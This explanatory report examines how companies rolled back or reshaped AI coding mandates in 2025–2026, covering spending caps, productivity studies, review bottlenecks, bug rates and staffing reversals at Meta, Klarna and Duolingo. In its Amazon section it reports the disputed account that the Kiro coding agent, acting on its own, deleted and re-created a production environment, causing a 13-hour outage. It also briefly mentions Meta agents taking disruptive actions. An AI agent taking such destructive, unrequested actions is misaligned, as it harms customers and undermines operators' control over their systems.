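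In the spring, The Pragmatic Engineer asked engineers and managers at 15 companies about spending on AI tools. About half of the companies were letting it rise while they tried to measure the results. One e-commerce company barred developers from writing code with any model weaker than Claude Opus 4.7, because a small error in released code could take hours to fix. The founder of an infrastructure company considered $2,000 a month, or $24,000 a year, tolerable for an engineer paid $200,000 to $400,000. A games studio had not introduced Claude Code because $200 a month per developer seemed too expensive.

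According to Constantin, Databricks gives its employees an unlimited AI budget, and Box, which sells online file storage, never ranked staff by AI use. Box fits SemiAnalysis's explanation, since a company that never rewarded token use has no contest to shut down. Databricks sells AI software, so a strict cap on its own engineers would be awkward to explain to customers. Even so, The Deep View reports that a Databricks vice-president acknowledged customers were watching costs as "the wheels started to come off" tokenmaxxing.

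Almost everyone in this debate has a commercial interest in it. At an event in June, leaders of several AI companies, which earn more when customers use more tokens, disputed that heavy token use was over, according to the technology newsletter Sources. Hassan El Mghari, who told reporters that high bills had turned companies against rewarding heavy use, works for Together AI, which supplies cheaper open models (The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad* (2026)). Nadella warned customers that they give up data as well as money when they use outside AI, while promoting Microsoft's alternative.

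### What a cap looks like

Spending caps vary widely. Apple cut some engineers' budgets from $300 to $200 a day in October 2026, according to *Apple tightens the purse strings on employee AI use* (Pandey, 2026). The lower budget still allows $4,200 a month, assuming 21 working days. The other amounts below, except Uber's, come from Huang and colleagues.

| Company | Monthly limit per employee |
|---|---|
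| Aerospace and defence manufacturer | $250 |
| Large pharmaceutical company | $500 |
| Cybersecurity company | $800 for juniors, $1,600 to $4,000 for senior staff |
| Uber | $1,500 for each coding tool |
| Workday and Stripe | About $2,000 |
| Apple, some engineers | About $4,200 |

Some of these limits stop work, while others only alert a manager. At the aerospace company, a few heavy users spent their $250 within four days and at first could not ask for more. At the cybersecurity company, a manager talks to employees who go over the limit but doesn't cut off their access. A large US airline has no standard allowance. It budgets tokens for each project, out of the same share of expected revenue that covers travel and contractors.

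Setting a cheaper default model is a gentler measure than capping spending. A travel-technology company with 1,500 employees changed everyone's default from Opus to Sonnet, a cheaper Claude model, though staff can still choose Opus. At a software company of about 2,000 people, changing the default cut costs by 30%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. This works because many people never think about the setting. Several managers told the newsletter that developers were using the most expensive model for trivial tasks.

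Model routing software chooses the model for each task, sending easy requests to cheap models and hard ones to powerful models. Uber applies the same principle to agents that split up their work. A strong model divides the task and checks the results, while weaker models do the well-defined parts. For its automatic code reviewer, Uber built a test from real pull requests with known bugs and compared ten configurations of models on accuracy and cost. Medisetty writes that the configuration Uber switched to found bugs more accurately and cost much less per pull request.

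Routing can also raise costs. A cheap model that fails twice before it succeeds may cost more than a strong one that succeeds on the first try, and the engineer waits longer. Uber therefore compares models by cost per completed task. A company that looks only at the price per token could lose more in engineers' time than it saves on its AI bill.

Employees also game spending caps. Those at companies with a Microsoft 365 subscription can use its basic Copilot chat without limit, and this does not count towards their budget. Huang and colleagues found that some draft their ideas there before using metered tokens on Claude or Codex. Unlike padding a query count, this probably saves the employer money.

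### Did use fall after the caps?

Uber has published the most complete figures. Its weekly requests grew 9.4-fold, while its spending has been level since April. The number of weekly users of its AI agents grew sevenfold between February and mid-August 2026. Uber found that, for the same model, 1,000 requests cost 34% less than at their peak and a session cost 52% less. A 34% cut offsets only about a 1.5-fold increase in requests, so either most of the growth came before April or Uber saved much more by moving work to cheaper models, a shift that Medisetty describes.

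Spending can also level off and still exceed the budget. If Uber used up its annual budget in about four months while costs were climbing, it was spending at least a quarter of that budget per month by April. Eight more months at that level would bring the year's total to at least three times the budget. This assumes that spending on coding tools followed the same course as Uber's AI spending as a whole.

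The growth in requests reflects engineers' habits less than it seems to, because automatic agents start a growing share of Uber's sessions. Uber has not published its total token count, and Rogelberg notes that Naga did not say whether the company was using more or less computing than earlier in the year.

There is less evidence from the autumn. Pandey reports that Apple was expanding its use of AI at work when it lowered the daily budgets, and that it was considering deeper cuts. In September The Pragmatic Engineer described companies moving to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, often at a much lower price. Switching can lower a company's bill even as its use of AI grows.

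Ramp's figures run to July, which is too early to show much of the June caps' effect. By then, monthly AI spending per employee had reached about $7,500 at the top 1% of its customers, $660 at the top 10% and $12 at the median, according to a chart reproduced in Akka's *15 Techniques to lower the cost of AI*. All three figures had risen since January 2024. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that the biggest spenders' costs jump by 50% or more in about one month out of four, so a single month of lower spending at one of them would mean little. Use is most likely to have fallen at companies such as Citi, which removed the strongest models, and at the aerospace manufacturer with the $250 limit, but neither has published figures that would show whether it did.

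## Did the tools deliver the gains that companies expected?

AI tools have raised many engineers' output, but by less than the boldest executives planned for, and only a minority of companies can see the gain in their profits. Meta's leaders had especially high expectations. Andrew Bosworth, its technology chief, told staff that some tasks had gone from taking hours to taking minutes, and that people would soon no longer be involved in some tasks, according to Business Today (2026). Janelle Gale, the head of people, wrote that a flatter structure with smaller teams would "make us more productive", according to Bloomberg's *Meta Moves 7,000 Workers Into AI Roles Ahead of Job Cuts* (2026).

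Bosworth may well have been right about some tasks, but a manager can't plan staffing from that without knowing how much of a job those tasks make up.

### A slowdown that felt like a speed-up

The best-known test of AI coding tools found that they slowed developers down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment, which METR ran between February and June 2025. Sixteen developers worked through 246 tasks in mature projects they had known for five years on average. Each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, so developers couldn't save it for the easy tasks, and each developer's work with AI could be compared with their own work without it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

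For a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, the developers expected AI to cut the time to 76 minutes, but with AI it took 119. Afterwards they still believed that AI had saved them 20%, which means they would have guessed that a task they had just finished in 119 minutes needed about 149 without it. The 19% slowdown is a loose estimate because only 16 people took part, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2% to 39%.

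The slowdown no longer applies because those models are long out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to discount what people report about their own speed. Anthropic's engineers, for example, reported a 50% productivity gain in a late 2025 company survey of 132 of them, according to the technical publisher O'Reilly.

### Why METR could not repeat the test

METR (2026) started a second experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones completed more than 800 tasks. The original developers finished tasks 18% faster with AI and the new ones 4% faster, but the margins of error for both groups include no effect. METR considers the results unreliable and thinks they probably underestimate the speedup.

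Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some refused to take part in METR's study. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose Ines, the hypothetical engineer, has four tasks that each take four hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to one hour each and doesn't speed up the others, so her total time falls from 16 hours to 10, a saving of 38%. If she keeps the two tasks that AI speeds up out of the experiment, it measures no saving.

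METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers choosier. Some left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, higher pay, and fixed tasks that developers don't choose.

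Developers who refuse to work without AI may not be faster with it. Developers in the 2025 study also liked the tools but were slower with them. The Next Web also suggests that bugs found later might cancel out the time saved. Still, turning down paid work to avoid coding by hand is stronger evidence than a survey answer, and METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

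The tools have improved. METR also measures the length of software tasks that a model completes half the time, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which developers in the 2025 study used, reached about one hour. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about twelve hours, and stronger models have followed. These test tasks are tidier than real work, so a twelvefold increase in task length does not mean that developers produce twelve times as much.

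### Forty per cent more, in the heaviest weeks

At Microsoft, Heilman and colleagues compared each engineer's weeks of heavy AI use with the same engineer's weeks of light use, so they did not need volunteers. They counted every suggestion, prompt and acceptance in GitHub Copilot for 16,223 engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They adjusted for the time each person spent coding and in a web browser, so that they would not mistake the effect of working longer for an effect of AI.

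| Copilot interactions in the week | Share of working weeks | Pull requests, compared with weeks of no use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | – |
| 1 to 41 | 22.6% | +21.0% |
| 42 to 164 | 22.5% | +39.4% |
| 165 or more | 22.4% | +40.5% |

The 40% gain applies only to the heaviest weeks of use. The average gain over a week without Copilot, weighted by how common each level of use was, is about 23%. Most of the gain also arrives at moderate use, so a usage target that pushed an engineer from 100 interactions a week to 300 would add almost nothing. Counting days of use instead of interactions gave a larger gain of 54% for weeks with four or more days, but that measure partly reflects how many days the engineer spent coding.

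The researchers tested other explanations for the gain. Use of Microsoft's AI assistant in Word or Outlook did not predict more pull requests. An engineer's Copilot use barely predicted teammates' output, so a deadline that kept the whole team busy is an unlikely explanation. The gain was largest, at 70%, for pull requests that touched seven or more files, which is evidence against engineers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

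Engineers still chose when to use Copilot. They may have used it most in weeks when the work suited it or when they felt unusually motivated, and Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out either explanation. This is the study's main weakness for an employer with a mandate. An engineer who spends a week untangling an old system may be right not to use Copilot, and ordering them to use it that week would not produce 40% more pull requests. The data also don't show whether anyone needed the extra pull requests.

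The adjustment for coding time could also make the estimate too low. If Copilot let an engineer finish early and do something else, the estimate would not include that benefit.

### Where the gain gets lost

Software.com, which monitors developers' work, found that the median developer writes code for 52 minutes a day. A tool that doubles the speed of coding would save 26 of those minutes, about 5% of an eight-hour day, so it can leave the working week much the same. This understates what agents can do, because they also help with reading and testing code.

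The extra code then has to pass through people. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on a remote computer. The combined effect of all three shrinks at almost every step towards the user:

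| What they counted | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A 30% rise in releases is a real gain. It would still disappoint an executive who had looked only at the lines of code.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with weak links, meaning that the slowest human stage limits the whole chain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next. The elasticity measures how well more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra code is useless without extra people to handle it.

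Suppose that code and review matter equally, and that 1 stands for the old amount of each. An elasticity of 0.25 then gives:

output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × review⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is 1 − 1/0.25. If the code doubles and review stays at 1, output rises to 1.21. With ten times the code, output reaches about 1.26, which is the ceiling. Doubling both code and review doubles output. The equal weights are only for illustration, but there is a ceiling at any weights when the elasticity is this low. A company that wants more from its coding agents therefore has to speed up review, testing and release, as the software company that He and colleagues studied did when it let machines do much of its reviewing.

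O'Reilly reports that test activity grew by 59% among customers of CircleCI, which runs automated tests for software teams. But at the median team, activity on the main branch, the version of the code that goes to users, fell by 7%. About three in ten runs on the main branch failed.

Some of the software that does get released has few users. Demirer and colleagues checked four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores, and found that more new apps have appeared since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The data exclude software that companies write for themselves, which many engineers under a mandate produce.

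Speed and value can also differ for one person. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in the spring and asked how much more value they created with AI, because asking about speed can mislead when people take on different tasks. In METR's example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of 20. The researcher is 20 times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only two hours of their time, the gain is one hour.

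### Four in ten companies see any profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. Some 37% of respondents attributed at least some operating profit to AI, about the same share as a year earlier, while the share of organisations using AI at scale rose from 38% to 44%. Only about 6% said that AI accounted for at least 5% of operating profit and had brought significant value.

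Meanwhile, 80% said AI had improved their own productivity. Gains lost along the production chain could explain part of this gap, as could wishful thinking. Nearly three quarters of the people who answered the question about their own productivity were executives or senior managers, who are poorly placed to judge how AI affects an engineer's day.

The profit figure covers every use of AI, not only coding, and is based on what respondents believe, since few companies can isolate AI's contribution in their accounts. Many respondents who saw no effect on company profit still reported lower costs or higher revenue in particular departments.

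The same survey offers some support for mandates. The 6% were more likely than others to make employees' AI use a factor in managing performance. They were also far more likely to have redesigned how work is done (nearly three quarters had, against one quarter of the others), which is the kind of change the weak-links account recommends. With only 92 people in the group, the survey can't separate the effects of the two practices or show whether either came before the profits.

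The gap between expectations and results was wider for staff cuts. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in 2026, 14% said that it had.

### Two plans that assumed AI could replace staff

Klarna and Meta both reversed staffing plans that relied on AI to do employees' work, but neither company withdrew an AI mandate as part of the reversal.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month, doing the work of 700 full-time agents. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to that year's profit. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people for customer service again. He said Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with lower quality.

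Klarna kept the assistant and estimated in November 2025 that it did the work of 853 agents. The reversal was therefore about how much to rely on AI alone. It is still one of the few cases where a chief executive has publicly cited poor results as the reason for changing course.

Meta's plan was much larger. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, August 2026) describes Project OT, short for Organisation Transformation, which Zuckerberg and his senior executives devised at a retreat in January. AI agents would do much of the daily work, and small groups of people would supervise them. Teams of three to five would replace teams of 10 to 20. Executives explored cutting many teams by up to 60%, with layoffs in May and November. Meta confirmed the 60% figure to Reuters but said that it applied to scenarios for certain teams and never to the whole company, according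 to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*.

If a team loses 60% of its people and has to do the same work, each person who stays must produce 2.5 times as much. In a June post, Bosworth reported that code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure had risen 220% in a year, to 3.2 times the earlier level. Changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen only 36%, to 1.36 times the earlier level, which is far short of 2.5. The two figures count different kinds of code, so the gap between them is only a rough measure of lost gains, but the 36% is the one that matters to users.

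On the night of May 19, hours before the first layoffs, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round. Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs the next day, around a tenth of its staff, and moved another 7,000 people into AI work.

Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* attributes the reversal to AI that "wasn't good enough", but Reuters could not establish what changed Zuckerberg's mind. Employees were in revolt by then, and some investors were questioning the company's spending. Weak results were probably part of the reason, since staff had warned about reliability in March and an April post described agents taking disruptive actions on a large scale. But Bosworth's feature figures came out after the decision, as did Zuckerberg's admission at a July town hall that progress with agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He still expected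 benefits within three to six months.

"Abandoned" also overstates the change, since at least 11 units had adopted the small teams by June, The Next Web reports. Meta did retreat on the number of employees per manager, which was as high as 50 in one new AI unit. Zuckerberg promised in June to scale this back, according to Paul's *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*.

The Pragmatic Engineer reports that some Meta teams lost 30% to 40% of their people and struggled to cope, partly because engineers who knew the systems had moved elsewhere. According to the newsletter, a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers, so a team of four can't fill one, however much code its agents write.

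Meta's engineers remained under pressure to use AI throughout. The company did not stop counting AI use in performance reviews until September, more than three months after Zuckerberg dropped the second round of layoffs.

### How often do poor results explain a rollback?

The public record rarely shows that the tools delivered the gains companies expected. But none of the companies with well-documented rollbacks of an AI mandate has said that it acted because the tools failed to raise output. Uber, Citi and Walmart limited use after costs climbed. Amazon closed its leaderboard amid padded token counts, and the Chinese medical-device company halved its target because branches complained about the time it took. Amazon's October memo comes closest to an admission, since it excuses engineers whose work does not benefit from current tools, but it concerns only particular kinds of work.

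Microsoft withdrew most of its Claude Code licences, but its own researchers linked the tool to higher output. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers merged 11% more pull requests in weeks when they used Claude Code than the same engineers did in weeks when they used neither Claude Code nor Copilot CLI, Microsoft's own product. In weeks when they used Copilot CLI, they merged 25% more.

No report or memo gives tool quality as Microsoft's reason, although this result could be used to argue that the company kept the better tool. The study came out in July, after the decision. The comparison is also shaky because Claude Code went first to particular divisions, whose work may differ. The researchers could not explain the gap.

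Companies' silence about poor results is weak evidence that results were good. Few executives want to announce that a policy they championed did not work, and many companies never measured output well enough to know. Companies know exactly how much they spend on tokens each month, but they have to judge for themselves what the extra code is worth. A complaint about cost may therefore also mean that the company can't tell what it is getting for the money. If managers could show that another $1,000 of tokens brought in $5,000 of revenue, a cap on token spending would be hard to defend.

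The McKinsey survey suggests, though, that cost is often a problem in its own right. One respondent in five said that operating costs were limiting their organisation's use of AI, while 60% expected to invest more in the coming year. The companies that reported the largest profits from AI were about three times as likely as others to say that cost was limiting their use of coding agents. These companies probably use agents the most, so they reach their budget limits sooner.

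## Did faulty code and outages lead to reversals?

Faulty code and outages have led companies to add checks on AI-assisted work, but no company with a well-documented AI mandate has said it dropped the mandate for this reason. The main case is Amazon. Between December 2025 and March 2026, its cloud business and online shop both had failures that the Financial Times linked to AI coding tools. Amazon disputed much of that reporting but still tightened its approval of code changes. It kept its target for weekly AI use.

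### The December failure at Amazon's cloud business

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. In December 2025, customers in one of its 39 regions lost Cost Explorer, a service that shows them what they spend on AWS. The outage lasted 13 hours, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The newspaper's sources said engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes on its own, and that it set out to "delete and re-create the environment". Amazon denied that AI caused the outage (CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* reports both accounts).

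Amazon replied the next day, in February 2026, with a public statement that GeekWire found unusually pointed. Amazon blamed user error, saying someone had misconfigured a role (the set of permissions that limits what a person or program can change). It said that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand, that the interruption was brief, and that no customer had contacted it about the failure.

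Both accounts can be true. A role with too much access would explain why an agent was able to delete a running system, but not why it did so. An engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, though an experienced one would probably have hesitated. In its statement, Amazon doesn't address what Kiro did.

The Financial Times also reported a second AWS failure involving AI tools. Amazon called that report "entirely false", and outsiders cannot determine who is right. Neither claim concerns the much larger AWS outage of October 2025, which disrupted Snapchat and Venmo for 15 hours. Amazon attributed that outage to a bug in its automation software.

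After the December failure, AWS began requiring a colleague's review for access to production, the running systems that customers use. The rule applies to both people and agents.

### Four serious failures in one week

In early March 2026 Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in a week, according to the Financial Times. In the worst, on March 5, shoppers could not check out, see prices or open their accounts for six hours. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon attributed it at the time to "a software code deployment". The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* reports, from internal documents, that Amazon lost 120,000 orders in an outage on March 2 and 6.3 million in the one on March 5.

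Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president who later closed the KiroRank leaderboard, used the weekly operations meeting of March 10 to examine the failures. A briefing note for the meeting described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius", meaning that a single fault spread widely. It listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the causes, along with new uses of AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards (Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026)). The reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted before the meeting, and the Financial Times saw both versions, according to Roytburg's *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (2026).

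Amazon then published a second rebuttal, saying that the week's incidents were unrelated to one another and that only one involved an AI tool. In that case, Amazon said, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company also said that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its initial claims.

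The line's deletion doesn't show whether it was true. Its author may have found that it was wrong, or a manager may have found it embarrassing. The briefing note also covered a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025, while Amazon's denial covers the outages of one week. And "AI-assisted changes" is a wider category than "AI-written code", because it can include a change that an engineer typed by hand on an AI tool's advice. Amazon admits that AI advice played a part in one retail outage, so that much is established. The claim that AI-assisted changes contributed to a longer run of failures rests on a document that Amazon staff wrote and then altered.

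### What did Amazon change about approvals?

The Financial Times reported, citing an email by Treadwell, that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon would need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. The Decoder notes that Amazon has always had code review, but that a separate approval for AI output would be new. Amazon says the report is false and that the company introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

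There is better evidence for a different rule. Business Insider, again using internal documents, described a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 of Amazon's most critical retail systems, such as ordering and payments. Engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it, according to NDTV. As described, the reset applied to every change to those systems, whether a person or AI wrote it. If so, Amazon's denial would be accurate, but engineers who used AI would still face stricter approval than before.

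Part of the reset may only have enforced an old rule. Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*, a summary of the Business Insider story, mentions a requirement that two people authorise code changes, which was missing or bypassed by engineers in some of the failures. That weakens the case against AI as the sole cause. Engineers under pressure to ship more code have more reason to skip a second approval, but nobody has produced evidence that this happened. Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October, which may have left fewer experienced people to check code.

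Treadwell called the new steps "controlled friction" and presented them as temporary. For the longer term he promised "deterministic and agentic safeguards", according to The HR Digest. Deterministic safeguards are fixed rules that block risky releases automatically. Agentic safeguards are AI agents that check the work, so Amazon planned to add more AI even though it had linked the failures to AI in its own note.

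### How more code can mean more failures

Users can run into more faults even if the code gets no worse. Suppose that Ines, the hypothetical engineer, reviews 20 changes a month from one colleague, each 35 lines long, for a total of 700 lines. The colleague starts using a coding agent and sends 40 changes a month of 61 lines each, roughly the growth that He and colleagues recorded at the company that doubled its output. Ines now has to read 2,440 lines, about three and a half times as many, in the same working hours.

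Ines can delay her colleague or approve changes without reading them closely. The second is easier, and human reviewers at that company did comment less often as the load grew. A fault she misses goes into the main version of the code and stays there until a customer runs into it. By then other engineers have built on it, which makes it harder to find and undo. At Amazon, some of the corrupted data took hours to repair.

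With invented figures for a whole team, the effect looks like this:

| Per month | Before the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 100 | 200 |
| Faulty changes (5% in both cases) | 5 | 10 |
| Faults that reviewers catch | 3 (60%) | 2 (20%) |
| Faults that reach users | 2 | 8 |

If the number of changes doubles and weaker review raises the share of faults that slips through from 40% to 80%, four times as many faults reach users, even though the code is exactly as good as before. The harm each fault does also depends on how far it spreads. The Business Insider story attributed some of Amazon's trouble to distribution systems that sent faulty updates everywhere at once. Those systems would spread a faulty update regardless of who wrote it.

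Other companies report the first half of this chain. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an October report by JetBrains, a maker of programming tools, in which teams complained of pressure on reviewers and worried about reliability. The second half is less certain, and some of it has improved. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026), from CircleCI's newsletter, draws on more than 22 million automated test and build runs from August 2026. CircleCI's customers were struggling with oversized changes and broken builds at the start of the year, but by August the success rate on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low and teams were repairing breakages sooner.

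Work was piling up earlier in the process instead. Activity on unmerged branches had grown 40% since the first quarter, and most teams were releasing no faster. A backlog is safer there than in production. CircleCI sells the testing service these teams use, so it benefits if people believe better testing helps, but its evidence for the recovery comes from logs rather than opinions.

### Do AI's changes contain more bugs?

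In the most direct comparison, *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026), a July preprint, found that agents' pull requests caused later bugs about as often as people's, and in many cases less often. To trace the bugs, the study picked out commits whose messages contained words such as "fix", "crash" or "broken", then used SZZ, a standard algorithm that traces the repaired lines back to the commit that introduced them.

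The method misses bugs that nobody has fixed yet. People may also give agents easier tasks than they keep for themselves, which would make the agents look better by comparison.

He and colleagues found that AI-labelled changes needed no extra bug fixes. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to make a bug fix in the same repository within a week of an AI-labelled change than within a week of another change. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to add a new feature, which has no connection with defects, and the remaining difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers call the result only suggestive because they could not see whether a fix touched the same files as the earlier change.

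Studies that scan code for warning signs are less reassuring. *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, a March 2026 preprint, examined 302,600 commits by five AI assistants in 6,299 GitHub repositories. The researchers ran an automatic scanner on the code before and after each commit to attribute each new problem to the AI. They found 484,366 problems, or 1.6 per commit. Of these, 89.3% were code smells, meaning code that works but is harder to maintain.

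The remaining tenth, some 52,000 correctness and security problems, comes to about one for every six commits. But a scanner's warning is not a proven bug, and a count of AI commits alone can't show whether people would have done better. The study's most useful figure for an employer is that 22.7% of the problems it tracked were still in the latest version of the code. A count of bug fixes in the following week would miss these lasting problems. The finding is also consistent with the study of Cursor projects, where scanner warnings rose by 30%.

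Scanners and bug trackers don't capture the mistakes an AI corrects before committing its code. *Between the Commits* (2026) uses session transcripts from one codebase written entirely by Claude to find such mistakes. Of the 105 times Claude wrote code, 15 (14.3%) included one. Eight of the mistakes were in the tests, four were in the program, and the other three were old tests that Claude had left in place after changing the program correctly.

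The 14.3% has no comparable figure for human developers, because records of their work usually begin at the commit. The researchers could also find only the errors that made a test fail. Without good tests, the four faulty pieces of code might have gone straight to a reviewer.

The most widely repeated number in this debate comes from CodeRabbit, which sells automatic code review. The company reported in December 2025 that AI-written code produces about 1.7 times as many issues as human code. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners think, includes the report among its sources, along with pieces from other sellers of review tools with titles such as "AI-Generated Code Needs AI-Generated Reviews". CodeRabbit could be right, but it counts whatever a review tool flags as an "issue", and it earns more when customers worry about issues.

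These results conflict less than they appear to. Several studies find that AI-written code is clumsier and triggers more warnings, while the two that looked for actual bugs found no clear increase per change. None of the studies measured outages.

### What developers say about quality and trust

DORA, a Google research programme that studies how teams deliver software, measures stability, which falls when more releases cause failures that need repair. Its September 2025 report used survey answers from nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025, *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report*). AI use went with higher throughput, "but often at the cost of stability" (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that he was not surprised, since teams under pressure to move faster usually put stability second.

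The invented table would produce that pattern. The pattern is also a correlation in self-reported data, so teams that were already rushing may both use more AI and break more things.

In May 2026 DORA published a report on the return on investment from AI. The podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026) summarises it as a warning that organisations without strong reviews and clear workflows multiply their problems when they introduce AI. The report also describes productivity dipping for the first one to three months before output climbs, so a company that judges a mandate during the dip will think worse of it than one that waits.

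The 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, collected 30,903 responses between June 23 and August 5, according to Antipov (2026), in *Программисты подсели на ИИ, но верить ему по-прежнему боятся*, a Russian report. Of the 14,304 people who answered the question on trust, these were the replies:

| How far respondents trust AI output | Share |
|---|---|
| When they can easily verify it | 48.0% |
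| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |

Stack Overflow (2026) combines everyone with some degree of trust in AI to get 87%, and calls this a huge increase from 31% the year before. The comparison is doubtful because someone who trusts AI only after checking its answer could reasonably have said in the previous survey that they did not trust it. The share who would rely on AI when it matters, 6.6%, is more telling.

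Most developers who work with AI also do not use it to run production systems, where Amazon's December failure happened. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that only 20% of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot such systems, although 73% of those who use coding assistants do so daily.

The 2025 edition found that 66% of respondents were bothered by AI answers that are almost right, and that 45.2% found debugging AI-written code more time-consuming (ADTmag, 2026). Models have improved a good deal since, but their output still needs correcting. In a 2026 survey by Atlassian, which makes software for development teams, engineering leaders said they spend more time managing and correcting AI output than developers do. The share of developers who said AI saves them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a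 year (InfoQ, *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell*, 2026).

Atlassian's figures fit the review problem well, because leaders often approve other people's changes, but the figures don't prove it. METR's finding about misjudged speed suggests that developers may have saved just as much time in 2026 and only become better at estimating it.

### More checks under the same mandate

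Few companies publish an account of what failed and why when AI-written code was involved. Amazon has come closest, and only because the press had already reported the story. Its two statements are each a few paragraphs long and leave out the internal reviews behind them.

AI more than doubled the number of code changes that Spotify's engineers merged each month. The music-streaming company has said it reviewed its quality and reliability controls in response to this increase, rather than to an outage. It changed how it tests and monitors software, how quickly it can undo a bad release, and which work gets priority when systems are under strain, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Most of these measures limit the damage from faults that get past review. They take little of reviewers' time, unlike requiring a second approval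 on every change.

The weak point in Amazon's approach is the amount of reviewing it requires. A target for AI use increases the number of changes, and a rule of two reviews per change increases the reviewing that each one needs. If a team doubles its changes and moves from one reviewer to two, it needs four times as many reviews. A company can manage that for 335 critical systems over 90 days, but probably not for all its code. The company that He and colleagues studied gave most of its reviewing to AI instead.

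Both choices leave the mandate in place, for sensible reasons. If AI's changes are no buggier than people's, a company that drops its mandate loses output when the problem lies in review and release. Amazon also sells AI tools, so it has a commercial reason not to blame them. A 90-day reset that began in March would have ended in June, and Amazon still had its 80% target in late October.

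## Have companies dropped the requirement or only changed it?

Most companies that reversed part of an AI mandate kept asking for AI use but changed how they count or pay for it. Duolingo and Meta are the two well-documented companies that dropped a requirement outright, and both dropped it only from performance reviews. Duolingo's case is easier to follow because its chief executive publicly announced the policy and later publicly explained why he had changed his mind.

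### Duolingo's "AI-first" memo

On April 28, 2025, Luis von Ahn sent all staff an email saying Duolingo would be "AI-first", and posted it on LinkedIn. Thurrott's *Duolingo is Going “AI-First”* reports that he compared the moment to 2012, when the company bet on phones while others were building apps as companions to their websites. He wrote that Duolingo would rather "take occasional small hits on quality" than miss the moment, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025).

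Von Ahn set five rules, which he called "constructive constraints". Willison reproduced them:

- Duolingo would gradually stop using contractors for work that AI can handle.
- It would look for AI use when hiring.
- It would evaluate AI use in performance reviews.
- It would approve new posts only for teams that could not automate more of their work.
- Most departments would start projects to change fundamentally how they work.

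The rules on hiring and reviews applied to individuals, while those on contractors and new positions put pressure on teams and their managers, much as Shopify's hiring rule does.

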